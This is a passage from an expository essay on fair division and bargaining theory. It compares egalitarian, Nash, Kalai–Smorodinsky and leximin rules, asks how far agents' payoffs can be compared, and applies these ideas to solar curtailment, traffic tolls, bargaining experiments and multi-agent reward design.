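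The waste does not arise if lowering one agent's payoff always makes it possible to raise everyone else's. Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian solution is then fully Pareto optimal. Kalai's characterisation of the proportional solutions includes a continuity axiom, but Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, found that continuity follows from the other axioms in this class of problems.

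Monotonicity alone does not favour equality. Kıbrıs points out that a dictatorial rule, which gives one agent as much as possible and leaves everyone else at the disagreement point, is also monotonic. Equality comes from applying symmetry to the square, which is a square only in the units we used to measure payoffs. If we tripled agent 2's numbers, the same proof would select a different physical agreement. So the theorem assumes that the agents' payoffs are comparable and gives no independent reason to believe it.

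Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, rejects the result because the egalitarian solution violates scale invariance. He argues that the solution is hard to justify on behavioural grounds, and that monotonicity is therefore too strong a condition. This is a good objection if the solution is meant to predict what bargainers will do. It is weaker if the solution is meant for an arbitrator who can compare the agents' gains, because such an arbitrator has no reason to want scale invariance.

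The theorem also extends from bargaining problems in which the only alternatives are unanimous agreement and no agreement to games in which smaller groups can reach their own agreements. Samet and Kalai (1985) showed in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

### Agreements reached in stages

Kalai had another argument for fixed proportions. Negotiators often settle a simple part of a problem first and leave the rest for later, and he proposed that this should not affect the final outcome. Under his *step-by-step* axiom, if the agents solve a smaller problem and then use its solution as the disagreement point for a larger one, they must reach the same outcome as in a single negotiation over the larger problem.

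The table below applies this test to the earlier example. In the two-stage version, the agents first agree on (0.75, 0.75), then bargain over the larger set with that outcome as their new disagreement point.

| Rule | Smaller set | Larger set, one negotiation | Larger set, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) | (0.79, 0.76) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.79, 0.76) |
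| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Under the Nash rule, agent 1 wants a single negotiation and agent 2 wants two stages, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reverses their preferences. Either way, the agents must first agree on an agenda, and neither rule settles that dispute. The egalitarian rule avoids it because equal gains from each stage add up to equal gains overall.

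Step-by-step negotiation also supports monotonicity. Nobody has to accept less in the second stage than they secured in the first, so if the two stages lead to the solution of the larger problem, that solution must give everyone at least as much as the solution of the smaller one.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, reaches the same family of solutions from an axiom about uncertainty. Suppose two firms are waiting to hear whether a regulator will permit a wider joint venture. Their talks might collapse before the decision, so both would benefit from an interim contract that improved what they would get in that case. But if the contract affected the final division, one firm might refuse to sign it. Rachmilevitch requires that the firms can always find an interim contract that improves both fallback payoffs and leaves the final outcome the same, whatever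 the regulator decides. (Roger Myerson had asked in 1981 for something different, that nobody should be hurt by agreeing on the final division early.)

Only the proportional solutions meet this requirement together with continuity, translation invariance and a guarantee that nobody ends up below the disagreement point. Rachmilevitch argues that writing one agreement for each possible decision would not be enough, because such agreements take effect only after the decision and so don't protect the firms while they wait.

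### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Someone who regards the units of payoffs as arbitrary cannot accept full monotonicity, because together with symmetry and weak Pareto optimality it leads to the egalitarian solution, which depends on those units. Kalai and Smorodinsky had already offered a compromise in 1975. Their solution gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point, and these fractions do not depend on the units.

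Kıbrıs illustrates the difference with negotiations between the European Union and a candidate country over the country's tariff on European goods. The tariff t lies between 0 and 1, the country's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get nothing if the talks fail. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all choose a tariff of 1/2. If we record the Union's payoff as 2(1 − t), the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3, while the other two stay at 1/2.

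Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*. As Kıbrıs states it, an agent must not lose when the feasible set grows and the other agents' maximum payoffs stay the same. In the example with (0.75, 0.75), the expansion left each agent's maximum at 1, so the condition protects both of them. The Nash rule fails even a weaker condition proposed by the economist Alvin Roth, which applies only when every agent's maximum is unchanged.

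The uniqueness proof for two agents resembles the proof of Kalai's theorem. If we rescale the payoffs so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and each agent's maximum is 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky point has equal payoffs (x, x). The shape with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1) lies inside the feasible set and is symmetric, so its solution is (x, x). Each agent's maximum is the same in both problems, so neither agent may get less than x in the full set, and since (x, x) is Pareto optimal, neither can get more.

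The solution's main drawback is that it violates contraction independence, as it did in the concert game when lotteries favouring Bach were forbidden. It is also not fully monotonic. In the same game, lifting the ban only adds options, but agent 2's payoff falls from 1.71 to 1.5. Individual monotonicity permits this loss because agent 1's maximum rises.

For two agents, the Nash solution is the only one that is Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and contraction independent. If individual monotonicity replaces contraction independence, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution qualifies. These are different solutions, so no solution meets all five conditions. The egalitarian solution can satisfy both contraction independence and individual monotonicity because it is not scale invariant.

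With more than two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also waste payoffs. Suppose agents 1 and 2 must share one unit, while agent 3 can have up to one unit of its own whatever they do. Each agent's maximum is 1, so the solution gives each agent 1/2 and leaves half of agent 3's unit unused. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) characterises a modified solution for any number of agents, which applies leximin to the fraction of its maximum gain that each agent receives. It would give agent 3 the whole unit.

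### Rawls's argument

Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off without using bargaining theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He thought they would have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, would care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum, and would find the risks of some alternatives unacceptable. Rawls argued that it is reasonable under these conditions to compare principles by their worst outcomes.

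The argument depends heavily on how Rawls described the choice. The economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he gave them an equal chance of occupying each position and concluded that they would choose to maximise average utility.

Rawls's principle was also narrower than the egalitarian rule. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* notes that inequalities must both benefit the least advantaged and belong to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and that basic liberties come first. The principle is for designing a society's institutions, so it does not necessarily apply to two negotiators dividing a surplus.

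### From two-person conflicts to leximin

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond made the concern for the worst-off more precise. Suppose that two people disagree about whether outcome x or y is better, and everyone else is indifferent. If one of the two is worse off than the other in both outcomes, *Hammond equity* requires society to rank the outcome that person prefers at least as high, however small their gain and however large the other person's loss. For example, (2, 3, 7) should rank at least as high as (1, 100, 7), because the first person prefers it and is worse off than the second in both.

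d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used a slightly stronger version in which the option that the worse-off person prefers must rank strictly higher. They combined it with anonymity, pairwise independence and strong Pareto optimality, which requires society to prefer an outcome that benefits someone and harms nobody. Leximin is the only ranking that meets all four conditions. They credited the core of the proof to Hammond, who in turn had credited the philosopher Steven Strasnick.

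An example shows how the proof works. Leximin ranks (2, 3, 3) above (1, 100, 100), but Hammond equity does not directly compare these lists, because all three payoffs differ. We can get from one to the other through intermediate steps:

(1, 100, 100) → (1.3, 2.9, 100) → (1.6, 2.9, 2.9) → (2, 3, 3).

In each of the first two steps, the worst-off person gains, one better-off person loses, and the third person is unaffected. Under Hammond equity, both steps are therefore improvements. The last step benefits everyone. Because the ranking is transitive, (2, 3, 3) must be better than (1, 100, 100), even though two people each lose 97 so that one can gain 1. Anonymity extends the method to cases where people trade places, since it lets us sort each list from worst-off to best-off before comparing.

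Several definitions of equity, including leximin, can be extended from two people to many. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that if society satisfies pairwise independence and settles every two-person conflict equitably under one of these definitions, its other choices are equitable in the same sense. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, derives leximin in a closely related way, using ordinal comparisons of inequality.

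These results depend mostly on Hammond equity, so a defender of leximin needs a reason to accept it. d'Aspremont and Gevers gave one based on the information available to the person making the judgment. Suppose we can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Then we cannot distinguish a choice between (1, 4) and (2, 3) from one between (1, 100) and (2, 3). In both cases, the same person is worse off throughout and the four payoffs come in the same order, so we must make the same choice. We must therefore side either always with the worse-off person or always with the better-off one.

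We can't avoid the choice by declaring a tie. If (1, 4) tied with (2, 3), it would also have to tie with (2.5, 3), because the payoffs are in the same order. But (2.5, 3) is better than (2, 3) for one person and no worse for the other, so it must rank higher, and the two can't both tie with (1, 4).

For larger groups, d'Aspremont and Gevers added the condition that people who are indifferent among all the options should not affect the ranking, however well off they are. A minimal equity axiom, which excludes the ranking that always favours the best-off, was then enough to give leximin. The argument is persuasive if we can't measure how much people gain or lose. If we can, someone who thinks the amounts matter can reject the premise that we should ignore them. d'Aspremont and Gevers wrote of the "extremism" of always siding with the worst-off person, which is clearest when everyone else prefers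 the other option.

### Ties and the cost of breaking them

The main formal weakness of the plain egalitarian rule is that it ties outcomes such as (2, 2) and (2, 100). Kalai's solution is worse in this respect, because it requires equal gains and so selects (2, 2). Leximin breaks the tie in favour of (2, 100).

But leximin is not continuous. Suppose the agents can reach (2, 100) and anything below it, with disagreement at (0, 0). Leximin chooses (2, 100). If they can also reach (2.01, 2.01), with lotteries and free disposal as before, leximin switches to that point, and agent 2 loses almost 98 units so that agent 1 can gain 0.01. Kalai's solution moves only from (2, 2) to (2.01, 2.01). If the payoffs are estimates, a tiny error in one agent's payoff can greatly change what the other receives under leximin.

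No other way of breaking ties would solve the problem. By strong Pareto optimality, (2, 100) is better than (2, 3). If the ranking is continuous, (2, 100) must also be better than (2 + ε, 3) when ε is small enough. But Hammond equity requires (2 + ε, 3) to rank at least as high as (2, 100), because agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 in both outcomes and prefers (2 + ε, 3). So no ranking can satisfy strong Pareto optimality, continuity and Hammond equity together.

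Leximin also lacks the properties that made equal gains attractive in bargaining. In the example it violates monotonicity, because a new option leaves agent 2 worse off. Rachmilevitch shows that the corresponding bargaining solution also fails the step-by-step axiom. Kalai's argument supports equal gains, which sometimes wastes payoffs, while Hammond's supports leximin, which avoids waste but whose outcome can change sharply after small changes to the problem.

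To avoid both defects, a designer can add a small multiple of the total to the smallest payoff and maximise the result. This welfare function is continuous and ranks (2, 100) above (2, 2), but it no longer gives the worst-off agent absolute priority. With a multiple of 0.01, for example, it also ranks (1.1, 100) above (2, 2).

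## Can one agent's reward be compared with another's?

The two rules differ partly in how they treat the units of each agent's reward. Nash treated these units as arbitrary, while the outcome chosen by the egalitarian rule depends on them.

### Changing one agent's units

Tripling agent 2's payoffs in the concert game changed the egalitarian and utilitarian choices but not the Nash choice. If we multiply those payoffs by k instead of 3, a lottery that gives A probability p yields (2 + 2p, k(2 − p)). For k between 1 and 4, the egalitarian rule equalizes the two payoffs by setting p = (2k − 2)/(k + 2). The total is 2 + 2k + (2 − k)p, so the utilitarian rule selects A when k is below 2 and B when k is above 2.

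| Factor k | Egalitarian probability of A | Utilitarian probability of A | Nash probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | any | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

When k is 3, the egalitarian lottery gives each agent 3.6. For agent 2, that is 1.2 in its old units, down from 2 before we multiplied its payoffs. The egalitarian rule gives agent 2 less because its larger numbers make it look better off. The utilitarian rule instead raises agent 2's payoff from 1 to 2 in the old units, because each old unit now counts three times. Once k reaches 4, each rule makes the choice that the other made originally.

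When k is 2, the game is symmetric and the fair coin satisfies all three rules. This is an instance of a general result that Nydegger and Owen note in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974). Only one choice of relative units lets a single agreement achieve both equal gains and the largest total, and that agreement is the Nash solution.

Many writers recommend Nash welfare as a good compromise between fairness and efficiency. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, call this misleading, because a trade-off between the total and its distribution presupposes that payoffs are comparable. The concert game supports their point. In the original units, the fair coin achieves neither the largest total nor the largest minimum gain, but in the units with k = 2 it achieves both. If payoffs aren't comparable, neither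 description is more correct than the other. If they are comparable, as when both agents are dividing money, the Nash rule does strike a particular balance between fairness and efficiency, and one can ask whether it is a good one.

### When only payoffs count

Between 1970 and 1980, the economists Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts worked out which rankings of outcomes are possible under different assumptions about how far agents' rewards can be compared. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates these results for engineers who automate the sharing of power, road space or network capacity. The paper uses costs, where lower is better, but the results also apply to payoffs with the signs reversed.

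Their starting point is the *welfarism theorem*. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, and society needs a complete and transitive ranking of them for every possible assignment of payoffs. The ranking must meet three conditions:

- *Pareto*: an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher.
- *Pairwise independence*: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' payoffs at those two.
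- *Continuity*: if x ranks at least as high as y throughout a sequence of payoff assignments, it still does so in the limit.

Then there is a continuous welfare function W such that, for every assignment of payoffs, x ranks at least as high as y exactly when W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) ≥ W(u₁(y), …, uₙ(y)).

The main step is to show that the identity of an outcome does not affect its ranking. If two outcomes give every agent the same payoff, they must tie, because a tiny improvement to either would put it ahead, and continuity forces a tie as that improvement shrinks to zero. Now suppose x and z have the same payoffs and y has different ones. Since x ties with z, society must rank x against y the same way it ranks z against y. By pairwise independence, each of these rankings depends only on the payoffs at the two outcomes involved. So we can replace x with any other outcome that has the same payoffs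 without changing the ranking against y.

W therefore cannot take into account, for example, an agent's claim to something it paid for or was promised, unless the claim affects the payoffs or the agent's weight. The theorem also leaves the form of W open, and comparability matters in choosing that form.

### Which comparisons have meaning

Hall and colleagues distinguish four cases of comparability. Each case lists the changes to payoffs that count as mere changes of notation, and a ranking is admissible if none of those changes affects it.

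| What we can compare | Changes that must not matter | A statement that keeps its meaning | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing across agents (*cardinal non-comparability*) | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with separate constants for each agent | Moving from z to x helps agent 1 twice as much as moving from z to y | Dictatorship, or Nash if there is a benchmark |
| Gains and losses (*cardinal unit comparability*) | auᵢ + bᵢ, with a common multiplier | Agent 1 gains more than agent 2 loses | Weighted sum |
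| Who is worse off (*ordinal level comparability*) | f(uᵢ), with the same increasing function f for everyone | Agent 2 is worse off than agent 1 | Payoff at a fixed position, such as the worst-off |
| Gains, losses and levels (*cardinal full comparability*) | auᵢ + b, with both constants in common | Both of the previous two statements | Average payoff, adjusted for inequality |

With unit comparability, each agent has its own offset, so only changes in payoffs can matter. Suppose that taking one unit from agent 2 and giving one to agent 1 were an improvement. If the ranking treats the agents anonymously, the reverse transfer would also be an improvement, but making both transfers changes nothing. Such transfers must therefore be neutral, so only the total matters. The doubling and halving argument that led to the product works the same way, with multiplication instead of addition. Without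 anonymity, the agents may have different weights.

Ordinal level comparability allows more drastic changes, provided they are the same for everyone. In Endriss's example, a society must rank income distributions knowing only one thing about the tax rules, that a higher gross income always means a higher net income. Suppose the payoffs in the concert game are incomes, and a tax takes 75 percent of everything above 2. Outcome A changes from (4, 1) to (2.5, 1), while B stays at (2, 2). The worst-off agent still does better under B. But the total at A falls from 5 to 3.5, below B's 4, and the product at A falls from 4 to 2.5, so it no longer ties with B's.

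Rescaling each agent's reward by its own positive factor never changes the Nash ranking but can change the egalitarian one. Applying the same increasing function to every agent's reward can change the Nash ranking but never the egalitarian one, so neither rule simply needs less information than the other.

The egalitarian rule's protection also does not extend to lotteries, because averaging payoffs makes sense only if the differences between them are meaningful. When A is (4, 3) and B is (2, 6), the rule chooses A with probability 0.8. If we square all four payoffs before averaging, that probability rises to about 0.82.

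Ordinal comparisons alone do not favour the worst-off. They are equally compatible with ranking outcomes by the median or the best-off agent. Hall and colleagues therefore add an equity condition, that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off agent never makes society worse off if it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. The median fails this test. A transfer that turns (1, 5, 9) into (2, 4, 9) lowers it from 5 to 4. Only the smallest payoff passes. (Leximin would also pass, but continuity has already excluded it.)

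Full comparability allows the most rules. One family of rules scores each outcome by adding 1 − γ times the average payoff to γ times the smallest payoff. In the concert game, these rules select A if γ is below 1/3 and B if it is above. More information about the payoffs cannot determine γ, because γ expresses how much the designer cares about the worst-off.

The egalitarian rule from bargaining theory does not fit neatly into the table because it needs a common unit and a disagreement point, but no comparison of levels. It compares each agent's gain over its disagreement payoff, and the subtraction cancels any constant added to that agent's payoffs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of rules that are admissible on these terms, including the sum, product and minimum of the gains. Anyone with both a common unit and a disagreement point must therefore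 choose between the egalitarian and Nash rules on other grounds.

### Why the Nash rule needs a benchmark

Under non-comparability, the only rankings that meet the conditions of the welfarism theorem are dictatorial, and anonymity excludes even those. The reason is easiest to see with two agents who disagree about two outcomes. Each agent has one payoff for each outcome, and with a suitable multiplier and offset we can turn those two payoffs into any other two numbers in the same order, so the ranking can depend only on which outcome each agent prefers. For example, if we multiply agent 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 by 500 and subtract 1,000, they become 1,000 and 0.

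Society must therefore settle every such conflict the same way. As in d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for leximin, a tie is impossible, so if agent 1 prevails in one conflict, agent 1 prevails in all of them.

Kenneth Arrow proved his impossibility theorem for agents who can only rank outcomes. Sen showed that the theorem still holds when we know how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, as long as we can't compare these strengths across agents.

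A benchmark provides a way out. Suppose the ranking of x and y may also depend on one fixed outcome o, which is worse for every agent than any other feasible outcome. Each agent now has three numbers, and the ratio

(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(o)) / (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(o))

stays the same whatever multiplier and offset we apply. Ratios of this kind are the information that Nakamura and Kaneko used to derive the product, and the same argument works here. Hall and colleagues call the relaxed condition *partial independence*. Elokda and colleagues claim that the Nash rule satisfies pairwise independence itself, which is true only if we hold the benchmark fixed. The result is no help to a designer who has no natural benchmark, and how to find one is a separate problem.

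If we drop anonymity, each gain can have its own exponent. Hall and colleagues suggest that exponents could reflect ownership, priority or the number of people an agent represents. If two investors who put in 300 and 100 share a profit of 80, exponents proportional to their investments give them 60 and 20, the same return per unit invested.

### Three ways to limit solar power

Hall and colleagues apply the scheme to households that generate solar power. When the grid cannot carry everything they produce, the operator must limit, or *curtail*, their output. Each household's loss is the number of kilowatts curtailed times the cost of a kilowatt to that household.

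If these costs are known and equal, the operator can compare losses and minimise the total. If it can tell only which household is worse off, it minimises the largest loss. If the costs differ and it cannot verify them, it maximises the product of the amounts accepted, which is the Nash rule with complete curtailment as the benchmark. Engineers know all three policies and call the last one proportional fairness.

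Suppose two households can each supply 8 kilowatts. The second is at the far end of the line, and each kilowatt it supplies uses twice as much capacity as one from the first, so the accepted amounts x₁ and x₂ must satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12.

| Rule | Kilowatts accepted, equal costs | Kilowatts accepted, far household's cost tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | (8, 2) | (0, 6) |
| Smallest maximum loss | (4, 4) | (0.8, 5.6) |
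| Nash | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |

Tripling the far household's numbers helps it under the egalitarian rule, whereas tripling agent 2's numbers in the concert game hurt agent 2. This is because the household's numbers measure losses, so larger numbers make it look worse off, while agent 2's measure gains. Whether an agent should exaggerate or understate its numbers under the egalitarian rule therefore depends on whether the designer asks about losses or gains.

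Elokda and colleagues argue that, because of such incentives, any mechanism that elicits honest reports should be scale invariant. But scale invariance only stops an agent from gaining by multiplying all its payoffs by the same factor. An agent can still gain by misreporting the ratio between its own payoffs. In the concert game, suppose agent 1 claims that Stravinsky is worth nothing to it, so that B's payoffs become (0, 2). The product is then 4p(2 − p), which is largest at p = 1, so the Nash rule gives agent 1 the Bach concert for certain.

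Measured data can replace reports if they are good enough. Hall and colleagues show that measured gains always give the right Nash ranking if each agent's measured gain equals λᵢ times its true gain raised to the power α, where λᵢ may differ between agents but α must be the same for all. The product of the measured gains is then a constant times a power of the true product, so it ranks outcomes in the same order.

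A household's first kilowatts replace power it would otherwise buy, the next ones run less important appliances, and only the rest are exported to the grid. The operator can't see what the first uses are worth. But if it takes zero exports as the benchmark, the household's gain above that benchmark is proportional to the power it exports, which a meter can record. The operator can then apply the Nash rule without knowing anything about the household's other uses of electricity. To apply the utilitarian rule, it would also need to know what an exported kilowatt is worth to each household.

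### Dividing each reward by its range

To get a common scale, designers often divide each agent's reward by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest rewards among the available outcomes. Tripling an agent's rewards also triples its range, so the result does not depend on the original units. In the concert game the ranges are 4 and 2, so dividing by them turns A into (1, 1/2) and B into (1/2, 1). The game is now symmetric, and the egalitarian rule selects the fair coin.

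Dividing each agent's costs by their range violates pairwise independence, because the ranking of two outcomes can then depend on the costs at a third. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two agents face costs of (2, 4) at outcome x, (4, 2) at y and (3, 3) at z. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie with a normalised total cost of 3. If only the costs at z change, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The total is then 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 for x and 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3 for y, so x ranks above y.

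Nobody's costs at x or y have changed, and z would not win in either case. Agent 2 still loses its equal claim to y, because its very high cost at z makes its other costs small by comparison. An agent that knew how the method worked could benefit by hiding such an outcome, or by inventing one for another agent.

Using a range that the designer fixes in advance would remove this problem, since the range would not vary with the available options. But this would not be neutral, because the designer would still be comparing agents by assuming that the difference between best and worst matters equally to all of them. An agent that is nearly indifferent among all the outcomes would count as much as one that could lose everything. Some people may want to defend that as a principle of equal influence.

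The Nash rule's ranking of two outcomes, x and y, also depends on the agents' rewards at the benchmark. Changing their rewards at any other outcome does not affect the ranking.

### Measuring the cost of selfish behaviour

Units also affect how researchers evaluate systems of self-interested agents. The *price of anarchy* is the highest welfare the agents could achieve, divided by their welfare in the worst equilibrium. Welfare here is usually the sum of the agents' payoffs.

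Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the price of anarchy, the largest total payoff divided by the equilibrium total, is 6/4, or 3/2. Tripling player 1's payoffs does not change what either player will do, but the largest total is now 13, reached when player 1 defects alone rather than when both cooperate. The equilibrium total is 8, so the price of anarchy rises to 13/8. If welfare is measured by the product of the payoffs instead of their sum, the ratio is 9/4 both before and after the tripling.

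Adding a constant to every agent's cost can also distort the price of anarchy. For travel times, where lower is better, this is the equilibrium time divided by the best time. Suppose drivers spend 30 minutes on a trip in equilibrium and could spend 20 under the best plan, giving a ratio of 1.5. If everyone must first drive for an hour on an approach road, the ratio falls to 90/80, or 1.125, although the congestion is the same. Shilov, He and colleagues avoid this by measuring each traveller's saving relative to the cost at which that traveller would stay at home. When they applied their *invariant price of anarchy* to the road network of Zurich, they found that efficiency estimates for the same tolls could differ substantially, depending on which payoffs they assumed to be comparable. If a city set its tolls to minimise the usual ratio, those tolls might therefore depend on its choice of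 units.

### What people do when they bargain

Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male students, who bargained face to face for real money. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one player could receive at most 60 cents. They also split it equally, as contraction independence requires, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts a split of 37.5 and 62.5 cents.

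The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to the first player and one cent to the second. If money measures payoffs, scale invariance and symmetry require 30 chips each, which would give the first player 60 cents and the second 30. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents. Each pair earned 80 cents in total, although giving all the chips to the first player would have earned 120. Nydegger and Owen concluded that people compare their payoffs whenever they can.

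One could object that cents are not utilities. The economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed a 1979 experiment to meet this objection, and they review it in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Their players divided lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If we set the utility of the prize to 1 and of nothing to 0, a player's expected utility equals the chance of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk. The Nash solution is then an equal split of the tickets, however much the prizes differ.

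When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75 and both players knew this, the player with the smaller prize received on average about 35 percentage points more of the tickets. A difference of 50 points would have made their expected winnings equal. When each player knew only the value of their own prize, the player with the larger prize received on average 2.5 points more. With equal prizes, there was no difference on average. There were only 11 pairs in the first condition and 8 in the second, but the pattern suggests that Nash's axiom holds when people can't compare their prizes and fails when they can.

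A later experiment by the same researchers suggests instead that players who could not compare money compared chips, rather than following the Nash solution. The players again divided chips, but in some games giving player 2 one more chip meant giving player 1 two fewer. Player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. If chips measure payoffs, the Nash solution gives them 75 and 37.5. Players who did not know what the other's chips were worth usually agreed on 50 each. The average difference between their shares was about 7 chips when the chips had equal value and 4 when they did not, whereas the Nash solution predicts 37.5.

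Roth and Malouf also tested whether people would waste gains to achieve equality, as Kalai's solution sometimes requires. In one game, player 1 could have up to a 60 percent chance of a larger prize and player 2 up to 30 percent, and raising one player's chance did not lower the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and only one agreed on 30 and 30. This result fits leximin better than a rule of strictly equal gains.

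*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports more recent evidence that supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo bargained in pairs over virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for money. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could exchange messages freely. The 12 treatments varied the eggs per hen, the taxes and the disagreement payoffs. The results were consistent with contraction independence but not with scale invariance, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted poorly.

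The most common agreement gave both people the same total earnings, which means unequal gains when their disagreement payoffs differ. Some people accepted it even when they would have earned more without an agreement. Such agreements became rare when one person would have had to give up 62 percent or more of their disagreement payoff.

These experiments are evidence against the Nash solution as a prediction of what people do when they can see each other's earnings. They are weaker evidence on whether the solution is fair, because the experimenters always provided a common unit, whether money, tickets or chips, and Nash's axiom covers cases without one. An egalitarian can fairly reply that such cases may be rarer than theorists assume, since people in the experiments settled on a basis for comparison within minutes.

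### What designers can compare

Egalitarians argue that designers, too, often have a basis for comparison. A transport authority can record how many minutes each district waits for a bus. A relief agency can count how many days of food each family has left, and it does not need a complete theory of welfare to see that a family with one day's supply is worse off than a family with thirty.

Even when rewards share a physical unit, equal amounts may not mean equal welfare. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a ten-minute delay matters more to someone about to miss a flight. Designers who equalise dollars or minutes choose to ignore these differences. This choice can be defensible, especially for a public body that must apply the same visible standard to everyone, but they should make it openly.

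Defenders of the Nash rule reply that the rewards of software agents usually have no common unit. A programmer can multiply an agent's rewards by 100 without changing which policy is best for it, and often picks the scale to make training easier. If two companies built their agents separately, a reward of 5 for one and 3 for the other does not show which is better off. This argument is strong when different people wrote the reward functions, but weaker when one designer wrote them all and gave every agent the same reward for the same thing, such as one point per parcel delivered. The rewards then share a unit, though the designer must still decide whether parcels are the right thing to equalise.

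Ignoring scale also has a price. Suppose two drivers want the last place in a fast lane, which is worth 100 to one and 1 to the other. The Nash rule tosses a fair coin, however urgent the first driver's journey is. Elokda and colleagues admit that Nash welfare gives trivial answers of this kind in many one-off problems. (Equalising the gains would be stranger still, since the urgent driver would get the place with a probability of only 1/101.)

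They propose applying the rule over many days instead. If each driver values the place at 10 on one day and 1 on another, and their urgent days differ, the product is largest when each gets the place on their own urgent day. The rule can account for urgency here because it compares each driver's values only with the same driver's values on other days.

Designers also usually know more about how agents' rewards compare than the non-comparability assumption implies. Suppose we are unsure of the right factor for agent 2's payoffs in the concert game, but confident that it lies between 1/2 and 3/2. For every factor in this range, the utilitarian rule selects A, and the egalitarian rule selects either B or a lottery that gives A at most a 29 percent chance. The Nash rule gives A a 50 percent chance, which an egalitarian would consider too high whatever the factor.

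## Where the zero of each agent's reward is set

The zero of an agent's payoffs is as arbitrary as their unit. Yet adding the same constant (an offset) to an agent's payoff in every outcome can change which outcome the egalitarian and Nash rules choose, depending on whether we apply them to gains or to raw rewards.

### Gains and raw rewards

If failure to agree counts as one of the outcomes, an offset b raises the disagreement payoff along with all the others, and it cancels from the gain:

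(uᵢ + b) − (dᵢ + b) = uᵢ − dᵢ.

Both rules then ignore offsets completely, even when each agent has a different one.

Programs often compute the smallest total reward, or the product of the total rewards, without first subtracting each agent's disagreement payoff. This treats that payoff as zero on the programmer's scale for every agent, whether or not zero means anything to the agents.

Endriss calls a ranking *zero independent* if adding a constant to each agent's payoffs, possibly a different one for each agent, never changes which of two lists ranks higher. Applied to raw payoffs, the utilitarian ranking is zero independent, but the egalitarian and Nash rankings are not. If every agent gets the same constant, the egalitarian ranking stays the same because the worst-off agent stays the worst-off, but the Nash ranking can still change. In the concert game, outcomes A and B both have a product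 of 4. Adding 1 to every payoff makes the product 10 for A and 9 for B, while subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes it 1.75 for A and 2.25 for B.

Designers can easily create offsets by accident in reinforcement learning. They often give an agent a small bonus for every step it keeps running, or a small penalty per step to encourage speed. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 to the agent's expected total reward.

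A constant added to each step's reward is an offset only if every outcome lasts equally long. Similarly, a constant added to each item's value is an offset only if the agent ends up with the same number of items in every outcome. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) overlooks this when it argues that Nash's theory cannot allow offsets because adding a constant to the value of each item can turn a profitable trade into a loss. In Nash's barter example, Bill trades four of his five items for three others, so adding 20 to the value of every item would turn his gain of 12 into a loss of 8. But this adds 100 to the outcome in which he keeps his five items and only 80 to the one in which he ends up with four, so it changes his preferences by giving him a new reason to own more items. In the same way, a bonus per step gives an agent a new reason to make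 a task last longer.

### The same constant for both agents

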